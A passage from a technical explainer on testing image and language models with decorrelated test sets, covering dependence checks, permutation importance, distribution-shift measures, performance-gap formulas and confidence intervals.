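The rise and fall in accuracy depended much more on the dataset than on the size of the model. Accuracy fell only slightly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where means and covariances are enough to generate recognisable digits. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, no model ever did better than guessing when pixels were sampled independently. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds makes single pixels a poor guide to the digit.

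Later work has found a similar order of learning in image generators. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a network to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real images and on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. It then kept improving on the real images, but its performance on the Gaussian ones levelled off. They also prove that, in a simplified model with d input coordinates, the number of samples needed to learn pairwise structure grows roughly in proportion to d. The number needed for fourth-order structure grows at least as fast as d³, unless the two kinds of structure are related.

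In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) removed simple statistics from the training data. Making the class means equal slowed learning in every network they tried. Making the covariances equal as well had mixed effects, and some advanced networks eventually reached a lower loss than on unedited images. The edit applied a different transformation to each class, so the edited images contained new information about their labels. Processing each class differently in a test set could have the same effect.

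It is less clear why networks learn in this order. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post" (2026)* suggests that networks may favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, which in natural data happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics.

### Language models on random text

For text, Belrose and colleagues generated unigram sequences by drawing each token independently according to its overall frequency. In a bigram sequence, each token depends only on the one before it, and 3-gram and 4-gram sequences use longer contexts. The researchers prove that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent of image moments. If one number is 1 when "pear" comes first and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when "apple" comes third and 0 otherwise, their product is 1 only when both are true. The average of that product is how often the two occur together.

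They tested saved versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on sequences of 2,049 tokens. The models only have to predict the next token, so the test needs no class labels. They measured loss in bits per byte of text. The lowest attainable average loss is the entropy of the source, which is 2.89 for unigram sequences and 2.04 for bigram sequences.

Loss on both unigram and bigram sequences reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. Image classifiers showed no second fall. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, the ability to adapt predictions to earlier tokens in the same sequence. By step 1,000, the largest model already predicted later tokens in unigram sequences somewhat better than earlier ones, and the difference was larger after step 8,000. For bigram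 sequences, the difference appeared only after step 8,000. The model may therefore reach a low final loss by adapting to the random text during the test, so a low loss doesn't mean that it predicts ordinary text from token frequencies.

Some of the smaller models got worse again late in training, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to retain the early statistics. On 3-gram sequences the loss only paused, and on 4-gram sequences it did not rise.

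Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for the same progression in predictions on real sentences. Across 1,418 model checkpoints, predictions first correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies and then with the frequencies of progressively longer sequences. The pattern held for Mamba and RWKV models as well as transformers. Correlation with the shorter sequences later declined, especially in large models. This decline is compatible with the second fall in Pythia's loss, since a large model can follow word frequencies less closely on ordinary text and still adapt to them on random text.

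In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built synthetic versions of a text dataset that preserve interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order. Transformers stopped improving on low-order interactions while they were still learning higher-order ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence about how data shape a model's abilities, but that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

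### Why a low final score is not a defect

In a photo of a goldfish, the arrangement of coloured pixels forms the fish's shape. Independent sampling removes that arrangement and leaves random coloured pixels, which a person couldn't label. A trained classifier that fails on such images may have learned what it should. A high score would be more worrying, because it could mean that the classifier relies on typical colours.

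Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues tested this in *How transformers learn structured data* (2024), using data for which the ideal answer is known. They generated sequences from a tree in which the label produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on until there are 16. Any pair of symbols can have only one parent, so the full sequence determines the label with certainty. They then made test sets with the same marginals but less of this structure. In the most extreme one, they sampled each of the 16 symbols independently given the label.

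A transformer trained on the full structure classified standard test sequences perfectly. It was less accurate on the filtered sets, but it matched the accuracy of an exact inference algorithm that assumes the structure of the training data. The transformer therefore lost accuracy because it applied the right rule for the training data to data with a different structure.

A reference model doesn't solve this problem for photographs. A network trained on independent pixels might do very well by averaging colours, but this could still be a poor way to recognise real goldfish. Real photographs also almost never look like coloured noise, so the overlap condition fails in practice. The test is more informative about a finished model when each shuffled unit is a meaningful feature, such as the block of background features in the cow and camel problem.

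## Checking that only the dependence has changed

A fall in accuracy on a decorrelated test set points to the removed dependence only if nothing else has changed, so the tester should check the set before looking at any scores. The table lists four checks and the result each would give on a sound version of the bird test.

| Check | How to run it | Sound result |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals | Count each label and each background in both sets | 50% waterbirds and 50% water in both |
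| Independence | Calculate the mutual information between label and background | 0 bits, compared with 0.53 in the standard set |
| Proxies | Train a classifier to predict the label with the bird covered | 50% accuracy |
| Artefacts | Train a classifier to tell new images from standard ones within a cell | 50% accuracy |

### Marginals and proxies

For a reweighted set, the tester adds up weights instead of counting images. The tester has to compare features outside the chosen pair cell by cell, because their overall frequency can change even in a sound set. Suppose the bird blends into its background in 10% of aligned images and 40% of conflicting ones. Images with a blended bird then make up 13% of the standard set and 25% of the decorrelated set, although each cell contains the same kind of images as before.

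A proxy is a feature that still predicts the label after the tester has balanced the labelled attribute. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each background, water and land, so the background label alone doesn't help predict the bird. If 80% of the waterbirds over water appear over the sea and 80% of the landbirds over water appear over lakes, a model that distinguishes sea from lake can label 80% of the water images correctly without using the bird. Guessing on the land images gets about half of them right, so its overall accuracy is about 65%.

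The tester can look for proxies by covering the bird in every image, training a new classifier on some of the decorrelated set and scoring it on the rest. The cover should be a rectangle of the same size in every image, since an exact cut-out would show the bird's shape. If the classifier beats chance, the tester can split the attribute into finer categories, here sea, lake and land, and rebalance the set.

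### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a label y and an attribute a, it is

I(Y; A) = Σ p(y, a) × log₂ [p(y, a) / (p(y) p(a))]

with the sum running over all cells. Unlike Pearson's coefficient, it is zero only when the variables are independent. In the standard bird set, the aligned cells are 1.8 times as large as they would be under independence, and the conflicting cells are 0.2 times as large. This gives

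0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits

An attribute that fully determined the bird would give one bit of information about it. With several attributes, the tester should treat their combination as a single variable, because checking them one at a time would miss a dependence on their exclusive-or.

Estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high on average, because chance imbalances look like dependence. For example, if a label and five binary attributes are all independent and evenly split, the estimated mutual information between the label and the 32 combinations of attributes will average about 0.12 bits in samples of 200 images. A single attribute that agreed with the label 70% of the time would give the same figure. If every image had a different combination of attributes, the estimate would be close to the maximum of one bit.

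Shuffling the labels many times and re-estimating the dependence each time shows how large an estimate chance alone produces. If the test set is small, an estimate within that range is only weak evidence of independence. For example, if 112 of 200 images are aligned instead of 100, a significance test at the usual 5% level won't detect the difference, but a classifier that uses only the background will score 56% instead of 50%.

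The number of images needed grows quickly with the number of attributes. Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens (2026), in *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions*, give the best possible rate for two variables with n and m possible values, where n is at least m. Up to a constant factor, it is

n^(2/3) m^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) + √(nm) / ε²

Here ε is the smallest departure from independence that the test must detect, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between cell shares. For a binary label and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 7,300 images with ten binary attributes and about 425,000 with twenty. A good advance estimate of the distribution, perhaps from older data, can shrink the first term but not the second.

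A neural network can test for dependence between continuous variables, which have no cells to count. Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (*Deep-testing*, 2026) trained one to distinguish simulated samples of independent pairs from simulated samples of dependent pairs. They gave it scatter plots, the values of nineteen existing measures of dependence, or both. Their method detected dependence more often overall than tests based on any of the nineteen measures alone, but it handles only two continuous variables at a time.

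For whole images, the classifier used to find proxies is a partial substitute. The label's entropy minus the classifier's average log loss on images it wasn't trained on, both in bits, estimates a lower bound on the mutual information between image and label. If the label is evenly split between two values and the loss is 0.9 bits, at least about 0.1 bits of dependence remain. If the classifier finds no dependence, it may be too weak to detect what is there.

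### Telling new images from old ones

Pasting, rendering and editing can leave traces that a network detects more easily than a person does. A classifier trained to separate the new images from the standard ones can reveal them, but 50% accuracy is the wrong target when all the cells are mixed together. Ye and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the accuracy of such a classifier can't exceed

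½ ∫ max{p(x), q(x)} dx

where p and q are the two distributions of images. For the bird sets, the limit is ½ × (45% + 25% + 25% + 45%) = 70%, even if the images have no artefacts. A classifier reaches it by guessing "standard" for aligned images and "decorrelated" for conflicting ones.

The tester should therefore compare images from the same cell, such as new and standard images of landbirds over water. If the classifier tells them apart with accuracy clearly above 50%, something besides the cell sizes has changed. With 200 images for scoring, accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 54% would be consistent with chance. If the classifier finds artefacts, the tester can put the standard images through the same editing process, for example by cutting out each bird and pasting it onto another background of the same type. Both sets then contain pasted images, as in Waterbirds, but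 the traces of editing still have to be equally visible in every cell.

### Overlap and extrapolation

In symbols, the overlap condition is

p_train(y, a) > 0 wherever p_test(y, a) > 0

The simplest check is to list each combination of feature values in the test beside its number of training examples. If a combination has no training examples, the model has to extrapolate, and having very few is almost as bad. With continuous features, hardly any exact combination occurs twice, so the tester has to count the training examples nearby.

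Shuffling one column at a time can easily break this condition. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy status. If a tester shuffles pregnancy status, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Those predictions depend on how the model happens to extrapolate, and there may be no correct labels to compare them with.

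### The Hooker and Mentch simulation

To find out how much extrapolation matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which they knew the true importance of every feature. The outcome was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε

where the noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.1. Each of the ten features was uniform between 0 and 1. All were independent except x₁ and x₂, which the researchers linked through a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9. This amounts to drawing two normal variables with that correlation and converting each to its percentile.

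They fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, and linear models to 2,000 examples. They then shuffled one feature at a time, ranked the features by how much the error rose, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. The features x₁ to x₅ have equal coefficients, so their average ranks should have been equal.

| Model | x₁ and x₂ independent | x₁ and x₂ correlated at 0.9 |
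|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Correct order | Correct order |
| Random forest | Correct order | x₁ and x₂ above x₃ to x₅, and often above x₉ |
| Neural network | Correct order | x₁ and x₂ above x₃ to x₅, and often above x₉ |

With a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one of the 2,000 training examples should have one feature in its top quarter and the other in its bottom quarter. After shuffling, about 250 do. The linear models kept the right order because a linear formula that fits the training data also applies to these combinations missing from it.

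In a variation where x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8 and should have ranked below x₃ to x₅, increasing the sample to 5,000 stopped weak correlations from distorting the ranking. When the correlations were strong, the larger sample moved x₁ and x₂ down the ranking, but they still ranked too high.

In a simpler experiment, Hooker and Mentch made y equal to x₁ plus noise, so that x₂ was irrelevant, and again correlated the two features at 0.9. Where there were training data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the corners without training data, some trees averaged examples with similar values of x₁ and others averaged examples with similar values of x₂, so x₂ affected the prediction. Neural networks also made x₂ seem important, but for a different reason. The predictions of 100 separately trained networks differed more from one another as inputs got farther from the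 training data, and this variation looked like an effect of x₂.

A flexible model can show a gap on a shuffled test even if it handles ordinary inputs correctly. Hooker and Mentch used small models and tabular data, so their simulation doesn't show how large this effect is in a modern image network.

### The dispute over impossible inputs

Researchers disagree about whether inputs like the pregnant man are useful. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, object that a model has not been trained on such combinations and will probably never receive them in use, so its behaviour on them can be misleading. Others answer that such inputs show what the model computes, whether or not they could occur in reality.

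Much of this debate concerns Shapley values, which divide a model's output for one input among its features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Calculating it requires filling in the features that are still unknown. One method ignores the known values when doing this, which breaks the dependence between features, as a decorrelated test does. The other draws only values that are likely given the known ones. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

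In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend breaking the dependence between features. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers the model receives as input. The real features may constrain each other, but anyone can change one input number and leave the others alone, and the model computes the effect of that intervention.

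Their main example has two bits that are always equal and a model that outputs the first bit and ignores the second. Suppose both are 1. If the dependence is kept, learning the second bit before the first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because it reveals the first bit. Learning it after the first adds nothing, so the second bit's Shapley value is the average of ½ and 0, or ¼. If the dependence is broken, its value is 0, which matches the model ignoring it.

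Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, including 1,000 trials on smartphone movement data. Breaking the dependence gave attributions closer to their reference answer, which was each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. But for a linear model, that product is the Shapley value obtained by breaking the dependence, so the experiments show that the calculation works but can't show which definition is better.

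Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and used both kinds of Shapley value to rank each applicant's features. Then they set the top-ranked features to their averages, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from the Shapley values that break the dependence, so that ranking was more useful to applicants who wanted a different decision from that model.

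In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. A sparse linear model often used only one gene from a correlated group. Here, keeping the dependence between genes recovered more of the 40, because it shared credit among correlated genes. They call this approach "true to the data" and the one that suited the loan case "true to the model".

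A decorrelated test measures how a particular model behaves, which is a reason to break the dependence between features. But the experiments by Janzing and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used linear models, which extrapolate predictably. If changing a feature changes the output of a random forest or neural network on an impossible input, the feature matters for that input but may not matter for ordinary ones. Measuring accuracy also requires a correct label for each input, while computing a Shapley value does not. A tester can therefore report separate scores for combinations that were common, rare and absent in training.

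### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids most impossible inputs by shuffling only the part of a feature that the others don't predict. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a model, such as a random forest, to predict the feature from all the others.
2. Subtract the prediction from each actual value to get a residual.
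3. Shuffle the residuals across examples and add them back to the predictions.

Suppose a borrower's income and other details predict yearly repayments of 10,000, but the actual figure is 12,000, so the residual is 2,000. Replacing that residual with another person's, −1,000, gives a new figure of 9,000, which is still plausible for that income.

Conditional permutation also removes a source of false alarms. A model trained on limited data may give a small weight to an irrelevant feature and offset it with slightly wrong weights on correlated features. Ordinary shuffling of the irrelevant feature removes this offset, so the error rises and the feature looks important. Chamma and colleagues prove for linear models that this false importance remains however large the test set is, but tends to zero under conditional permutation.

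However, conditional permutation can miss a model's reliance on a feature that other features predict well. Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear model, a feature's conditional importance is proportional to its coefficient squared times the part of its variance that the other features don't explain. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, that part is 19% of the variance, so the importance is 19% of what ordinary shuffling gives. At a correlation of 0.99, it is 2%. If one feature exactly duplicates another, its conditional importance is zero even if the model uses nothing else.

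The equivalent in the bird test is to shuffle backgrounds only among birds of the same type. This would keep the dependence that a decorrelated test is meant to remove. Nine in ten birds would still be on their usual background, so the background-based classifier would still score 90%.

Hooker and Mentch also suggest shuffling a feature and then training a new model. This avoids extrapolation, but it shows whether a model needs the feature, not whether the original model used it. When they predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important if they shuffled it in a trained random forest, but quite unimportant if they trained a new forest after shuffling. For correlated features, they consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle pairs together and then retrain.

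### Auditing a test set with OoD-Bench

The checks so far mostly concern attributes that the tester has named. The two measures in OoD-Bench can also pick up changes that nobody thought to label. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution and z the features that don't determine the label. Ye and colleagues define diversity shift (D_div) and correlation shift (D_cor) as

D_div(p, q) = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

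D_cor(p, q) = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

S contains the feature values that occur in only one distribution, and T contains those that occur in both. The square root gives less weight to values that are rare in either distribution. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

For the bird sets, z is the background. Water makes up half of each set, and the share of waterbirds among water images changes from 90% to 50%. The calculation for land is the same, so

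D_cor = ½ × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.4

and D_div is 0. Reversing the correlation would give a D_cor of 0.8.

When the relevant features have no labels, Ye and colleagues estimate the measures as follows:

1. Train a network to tell which set an example comes from, given the input and its label. Sample the sets equally, and the classes equally within each set.
2. Take the eight features that the network has learned to extract from each input.
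3. Estimate how densely each set fills this feature space, both overall and for each label.
4. Sample 10,000 points. Where either density is almost zero, add the difference between the densities to the diversity shift.
5. Sample again for each label. Where both densities are large enough, add the difference in how the features predict the label to the correlation shift.

They checked the method on coloured digits. In the table, their correlation setting is taken to be the share of digits with one particular pairing of colour and label. That share was 10% in training. The last column gives the earth mover's distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are.

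| Share in the test set | D_cor from the formula | Estimated D_cor | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The estimates follow the change in correlation but are somewhat low. The earth mover's distance barely changes, so a tester who relied on it could miss a complete reversal of the correlation. In a version of CelebA with hair colour as the label and sex as the attribute, 92% to 96% of the training faces followed the correlation and the test cells were equal in size. This implies a D_cor of 0.42 to 0.46, but the estimate was only 0.29.

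A tester can audit a decorrelated set by measuring its diversity shift and correlation shift relative to the standard set. As a baseline, the tester can take the same measurements between two halves of the standard set. Both baseline values should be near zero. For the decorrelated set, diversity shift should also be near zero, and correlation shift should be close to the value calculated from the cell sizes. Higher diversity shift suggests artefacts or unfamiliar feature values. Higher correlation shift suggests that the link between the label and some other feature has changed too. This can happen even in carefully collected data. ImageNet-V2, a new test set that looks almost identical to the photograph collection ImageNet, had an estimated correlation shift of 0.49.

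Diversity shift and correlation shift don't replace the overlap check. If every training image were aligned and the test set contained all four combinations of class and background in equal numbers, both backgrounds would still occur in both sets. Diversity shift would be 0 and correlation shift 0.5, and neither value would show that half the test images came from combinations absent from training. Sampling the classes equally also hides any change in label frequency.

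The estimates can also be unstable. For Camelyon, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 with an error of 0.80, although the true value can't exceed 1. On the coloured digits, one network's estimated correlation shift ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across five data splits after short training, and from 0.82 to 0.98 after longer training. A tester should therefore repeat the estimate with several splits and networks before using it to reject a test set.

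## Measuring the gap in performance

Once the test set has passed its checks, the tester scores the model on it and subtracts the result from the model's score on the standard set. If the label and the attribute each have two equally common values, the gap depends on only three numbers. Let q be the share of aligned images, a the model's accuracy on them (not the attribute, as in earlier formulas) and c its accuracy on conflicting images. Even marginals force the two aligned cells to be the same size, so a is the plain average of their accuracies at any q. The same is true of c and the conflicting cells. Overall accuracy is therefore

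accuracy(q) = qa + (1 − q)c

On the decorrelated set q is 0.5, which gives

gap = [qa + (1 − q)c] − [0.5a + 0.5c] = (q − 0.5)(a − c)

The first factor depends only on the data, and the second depends on the model's accuracy in each kind of cell. For example, the bird classifier gets 98% of aligned images and 60% of conflicting images right. With q at 0.9, it scores 94.2% on the standard set and 79.0% on the decorrelated set, so its gap is 0.4 × 38 = 15.2 points. With the correlation reversed, so that q is 0.1, it scores 63.8%.

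The same classifier has a smaller gap if the correlation in the standard set is weaker:

| Aligned images in the standard set | Standard accuracy | Decorrelated accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82.8% | 79.0% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 86.6% | 79.0% | 7.6 |
| 90% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 15.2 |
| 99% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 18.6 |

A classifier whose aligned and conflicting accuracies differ by half as much, 19 points, could also have a gap of 7.6 points on data where 90% of the images are aligned. Gaps from different datasets therefore can't be compared on their own, so a tester should also report the accuracy in every cell.

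With uneven marginals, the gap for two binary variables becomes

gap = D × (sum of the two aligned accuracies − sum of the two conflicting accuracies)

where D is the share of images in one aligned cell minus the share it would have under independence. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of images are aligned. Most images show landbirds and most show land, so 63% would still be aligned if bird and background were independent. A classifier with 98% accuracy in both aligned cells and 60% in both conflicting ones would have a gap of about 12 points. Its score would drop by 17 points on the published test set, because that set also makes water backgrounds more common.

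The gap depends on the second test as much as on the first. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) uses the same subtraction for sound classifiers that learn each class from one or five labelled clips. Each clip mixes a foreground sound, such as a cough, with a quieter background, such as a vacuum cleaner. In the shifted test, a clip may have a background that accompanies another class. The gap grew as the researchers made the shift harder. Because the background can suggest the wrong class, the gap can be larger than one measured on a test where background and class are independent.

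### Choosing a metric

The formula works for any score averaged over images, including log loss, as long as a and c are that score's averages in the aligned and conflicting cells. Log loss also changes when the network becomes less confident but predicts the same labels, though a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

Some metrics change when only the label frequencies change. Suppose a detector flags 90% of patients with a disease and clears 70% of those without it. Its log loss averages 0.3 on the first group and 0.7 on the second, its AUC is 0.88, and its worst-cell accuracy is 60%.

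| Metric | Half the patients have the disease | A tenth have it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Precision | 75% | 25% |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the 90% and 70%) | 80% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Worst-cell accuracy | 60% | 60% |

A decorrelated set that keeps the marginals avoids this problem, but a matched set usually doesn't. In their paper on *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across patient groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) report that their skin lesion classifier's accuracy differed significantly between groups, but its AUC did not. The accuracy differed apparently mainly because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others.

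AUC has its own complication, which is that it compares pairs of images and so doesn't change in a straight line with q. Consider a classifier that gives these scores for "waterbird":

- 0.9 to waterbirds over water
- 0.6 to landbirds over water
- 0.4 to waterbirds over land
- 0.1 to landbirds over land

A waterbird gets a lower score than a landbird only if both images are conflicting, so the AUC is 1 − (1 − q)². This gives 0.99 on the standard set, 0.75 on the decorrelated set and 0.19 on the reversed set. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy on the same three sets is 90%, 50% and 10%.

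This classifier ranks every waterbird above every landbird within each background, so its AUC is 1 on each. Averaging the two AUCs would therefore hide the shortcut completely. Sutariya and Petersen found a milder case in chest X-rays. With one cut-off for everyone, their model correctly kept X-rays with a finding out of the "no finding" category at significantly different rates across racial groups, although the AUCs did not differ significantly. A tester should calculate AUC on the whole decorrelated set and also report accuracy at the cut-off that people will use.

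Worst-cell accuracy has no gap, because changing the number of images in a cell doesn't change the model's expected accuracy there. The decorrelated set only gives a more precise estimate. Worst-cell accuracy can still reveal much more than average accuracy. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, trained networks on Waterbirds with the invariance method IRM. When they removed a strong spurious bias shared by the training environments, overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 87%, but accuracy in the worst group rose from 74% to 86%.

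Measured worst-cell accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in all four cells and each cell has 50 images, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 86%. Low accuracy in the worst cell also doesn't necessarily come from a shortcut, since one type of bird may be harder to recognise.

### Sweeping the correlation

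Instead of comparing two test sets, a tester can build many, with q running from near 0 to near 1, and plot the score against q. For accuracy, the plot should be a straight line from c to a, which a tester who knows c and a can draw without further tests. Testing the extra sets still helps check whether only the cell sizes have changed. If the plot bends by more than sampling error would explain, the images within the cells have changed too.

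Makar and colleagues ran such a sweep with gulls as the waterbirds and warblers as the landbirds. They trained some networks on data with q at 0.9 and others on data with q at 0.5, then plotted AUC on test sets with a range of correlations. Each curve is the average of 20 simulations, each with its own split of the data and its own pairings of birds and backgrounds.

The networks trained at 0.5 kept their performance across the range, but some did better than others throughout. Among those trained at 0.9, the network with both importance weights and an invariance penalty outperformed the others by the most at correlations far from 0.9. The researchers note that even this network depended somewhat on the background. A version with a strictly enforced penalty and no weights was fairly stable but performed poorly. Log loss and the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities)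 led to the same conclusions as AUC.

The quality of the backgrounds affected the comparison. Some of the original water scenes showed small ponds that mostly reflected the surrounding trees, so the main experiment used only 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes. The researchers rotated, zoomed and brightened or darkened these to make thousands more. When they repeated the experiment with all the original scenes, results for training at 0.5 varied more and no method clearly did best.

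### The reference model

The networks trained at 0.5 can also serve as reference models, to show how much of a gap comes from conflicting images simply being harder. Let S and D be scores on the standard and decorrelated sets, with M for the model and R for the reference. The model's gap then splits into two parts:

S_M − D_M = (S_R − D_R) + [(S_M − D_M) − (S_R − D_R)]

The first part estimates what any model would lose, and the second is this model's extra loss. Suppose the reference classifies 95% of aligned and 85% of conflicting bird images correctly. It then scores 94% on the standard set and 90% on the decorrelated set, a gap of 4 points. Of the other classifier's 15.2-point gap, 4 points would come from harder images and 11.2 from the classifier itself. The 11.2 is the sum of the 11 points by which it trails the reference on the decorrelated set and the 0.2 points by which it leads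 on the standard set.

The accuracy of this split depends on the reference network. If the reference had fewer training images or less careful tuning, it may do badly on difficult images that a better network would get right, which would make the estimate of the unavoidable loss too high. The two networks should have the same architecture, number of training images and tuning budget.

*SpurBreast* (2025), a dataset of breast MRI scans, includes baseline training sets without spurious correlations. When the scanner's magnetic field strength predicted the label in training, networks reached nearly 100% validation accuracy but only about 50% test accuracy. When ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery predicted the label, test accuracy stayed above 70%. How much of the remaining error came from those correlations depends on the test accuracy of networks trained on the baseline sets.

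Zhou and colleagues used a different kind of reference in a version of Colored MNIST, a network that received the digits in greyscale and so could not use colour. They compared it with networks trained on the coloured digits. The table shows average accuracy on shifted test data over five runs. The "colour suppressed" network was trained on coloured digits in a way that discouraged it from using colour.

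| Training images | Greyscale | Colour suppressed | Ordinary training | Ordinary training's shortfall from greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 13 points |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 3 points |

With 500 training images, the ordinary network misread 31% of the test digits. The greyscale network misread 18%, so more than half of the ordinary network's errors would probably have remained without the colour shortcut. With 2,000 images, both networks improved and the difference between their error rates almost disappeared. A tester could not tell from the ordinary network's scores alone how much of its 21-point improvement came from learning the digits better and how much from relying less on colour.

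Zhou and colleagues advise caution because the greyscale network receives a different input. Removing colour simplifies the task as well as removing the shortcut, so the 13 points may overstate the harm from relying on colour. The colour-suppressed network received the same input as the ordinary one and outperformed it by 5.5 points with 500 images and by 1.5 points with 2,000. The comparison has no scores on data with the training correlation, so it measures D_R − D_M rather than the gap itself.

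### Confidence intervals and rare cells

If the standard and decorrelated sets contain different images, their sampling errors are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent scores as

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 images in each set, the bird classifier's scores of 94.2% and 79.0% have standard errors of 0.7 and 1.3 points. The gap between them is 15.2 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of ±2.9 points.

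A tester can get a narrower interval by pooling the two sets within each cell, provided the images in a cell are of the same kind in both sets. Together the sets have 1,400 aligned and 600 conflicting images. Estimating a and c from all of them and putting the estimates into the gap formula gives 15.2 ± 1.6.

Badgeley and colleagues used DeLong's test for independent samples to compare AUCs across their hip fracture test sets. AUC did not differ significantly between the ordinary test set and the one with random controls (p = 0.96), but it was significantly lower with controls matched on patient variables than with random controls (p = 0.003). The random-control and matched-control sets contained the same fracture images, so their errors were not independent. Ignoring this overlap usually makes the test less sensitive, so it is unlikely to explain the significant result.

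Paired sets contain two versions of each input, for example the same bird pasted once onto water and once onto land. The tester subtracts the two results for each bird and calculates the standard error from those differences. Miller recommends this method for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model on two versions of each image:

variance of the difference = Var₁ + Var₂ − 2 × Cov

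The covariance is large when the same birds are easy in both versions. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 1,000 birds on their usual background and 70% on the other, and the 70% are all among the 80%. With q at 0.9, the gap is 4 points, and its 95% interval is 3.3 to 4.7 with pairing but 2.5 to 5.5 with 1,000 separate images of each kind. Pairing would help the classifier with 98% and 60% accuracy much less, because it gets almost every aligned image right, so its aligned results contain little information about which birds are difficult.

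These formulas assume that images, or pairs of images, are independent. A composed test set may use the same bird or background many times, and a medical one may contain several scans of each patient. The tester then has to calculate the standard error from groups of related images. In Miller's example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

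The conflicting cells usually limit the precision. Estimating an accuracy of 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 conflicting images, and estimating it to within 10 points takes about 90. A standard set with 10% conflicting images would need 3,700 images to supply 370 of them, and one with 2% would need 18,500. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, a tester with unpaired images needs about

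n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + c(1 − c)] / (a − c)²

images of each kind. If a is 95% and c is 90%, which gives a gap of 2 points when q is 0.9, n is about 430.

Many published subgroup analyses fall short of such numbers. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two clinical models, and only 57 of its 156 patient subgroups were large enough for adequate statistical power. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that when intervals are wide and overlap, the data are inconclusive and don't show that the model performs equally well in every group.

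Small cells also need a different confidence interval. If a model gets 49 of 50 images right, the usual formula gives 98% ± 3.9 points, which extends above 100%. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for accuracies, runs from 89.5% to 99.6%.

### Several training runs

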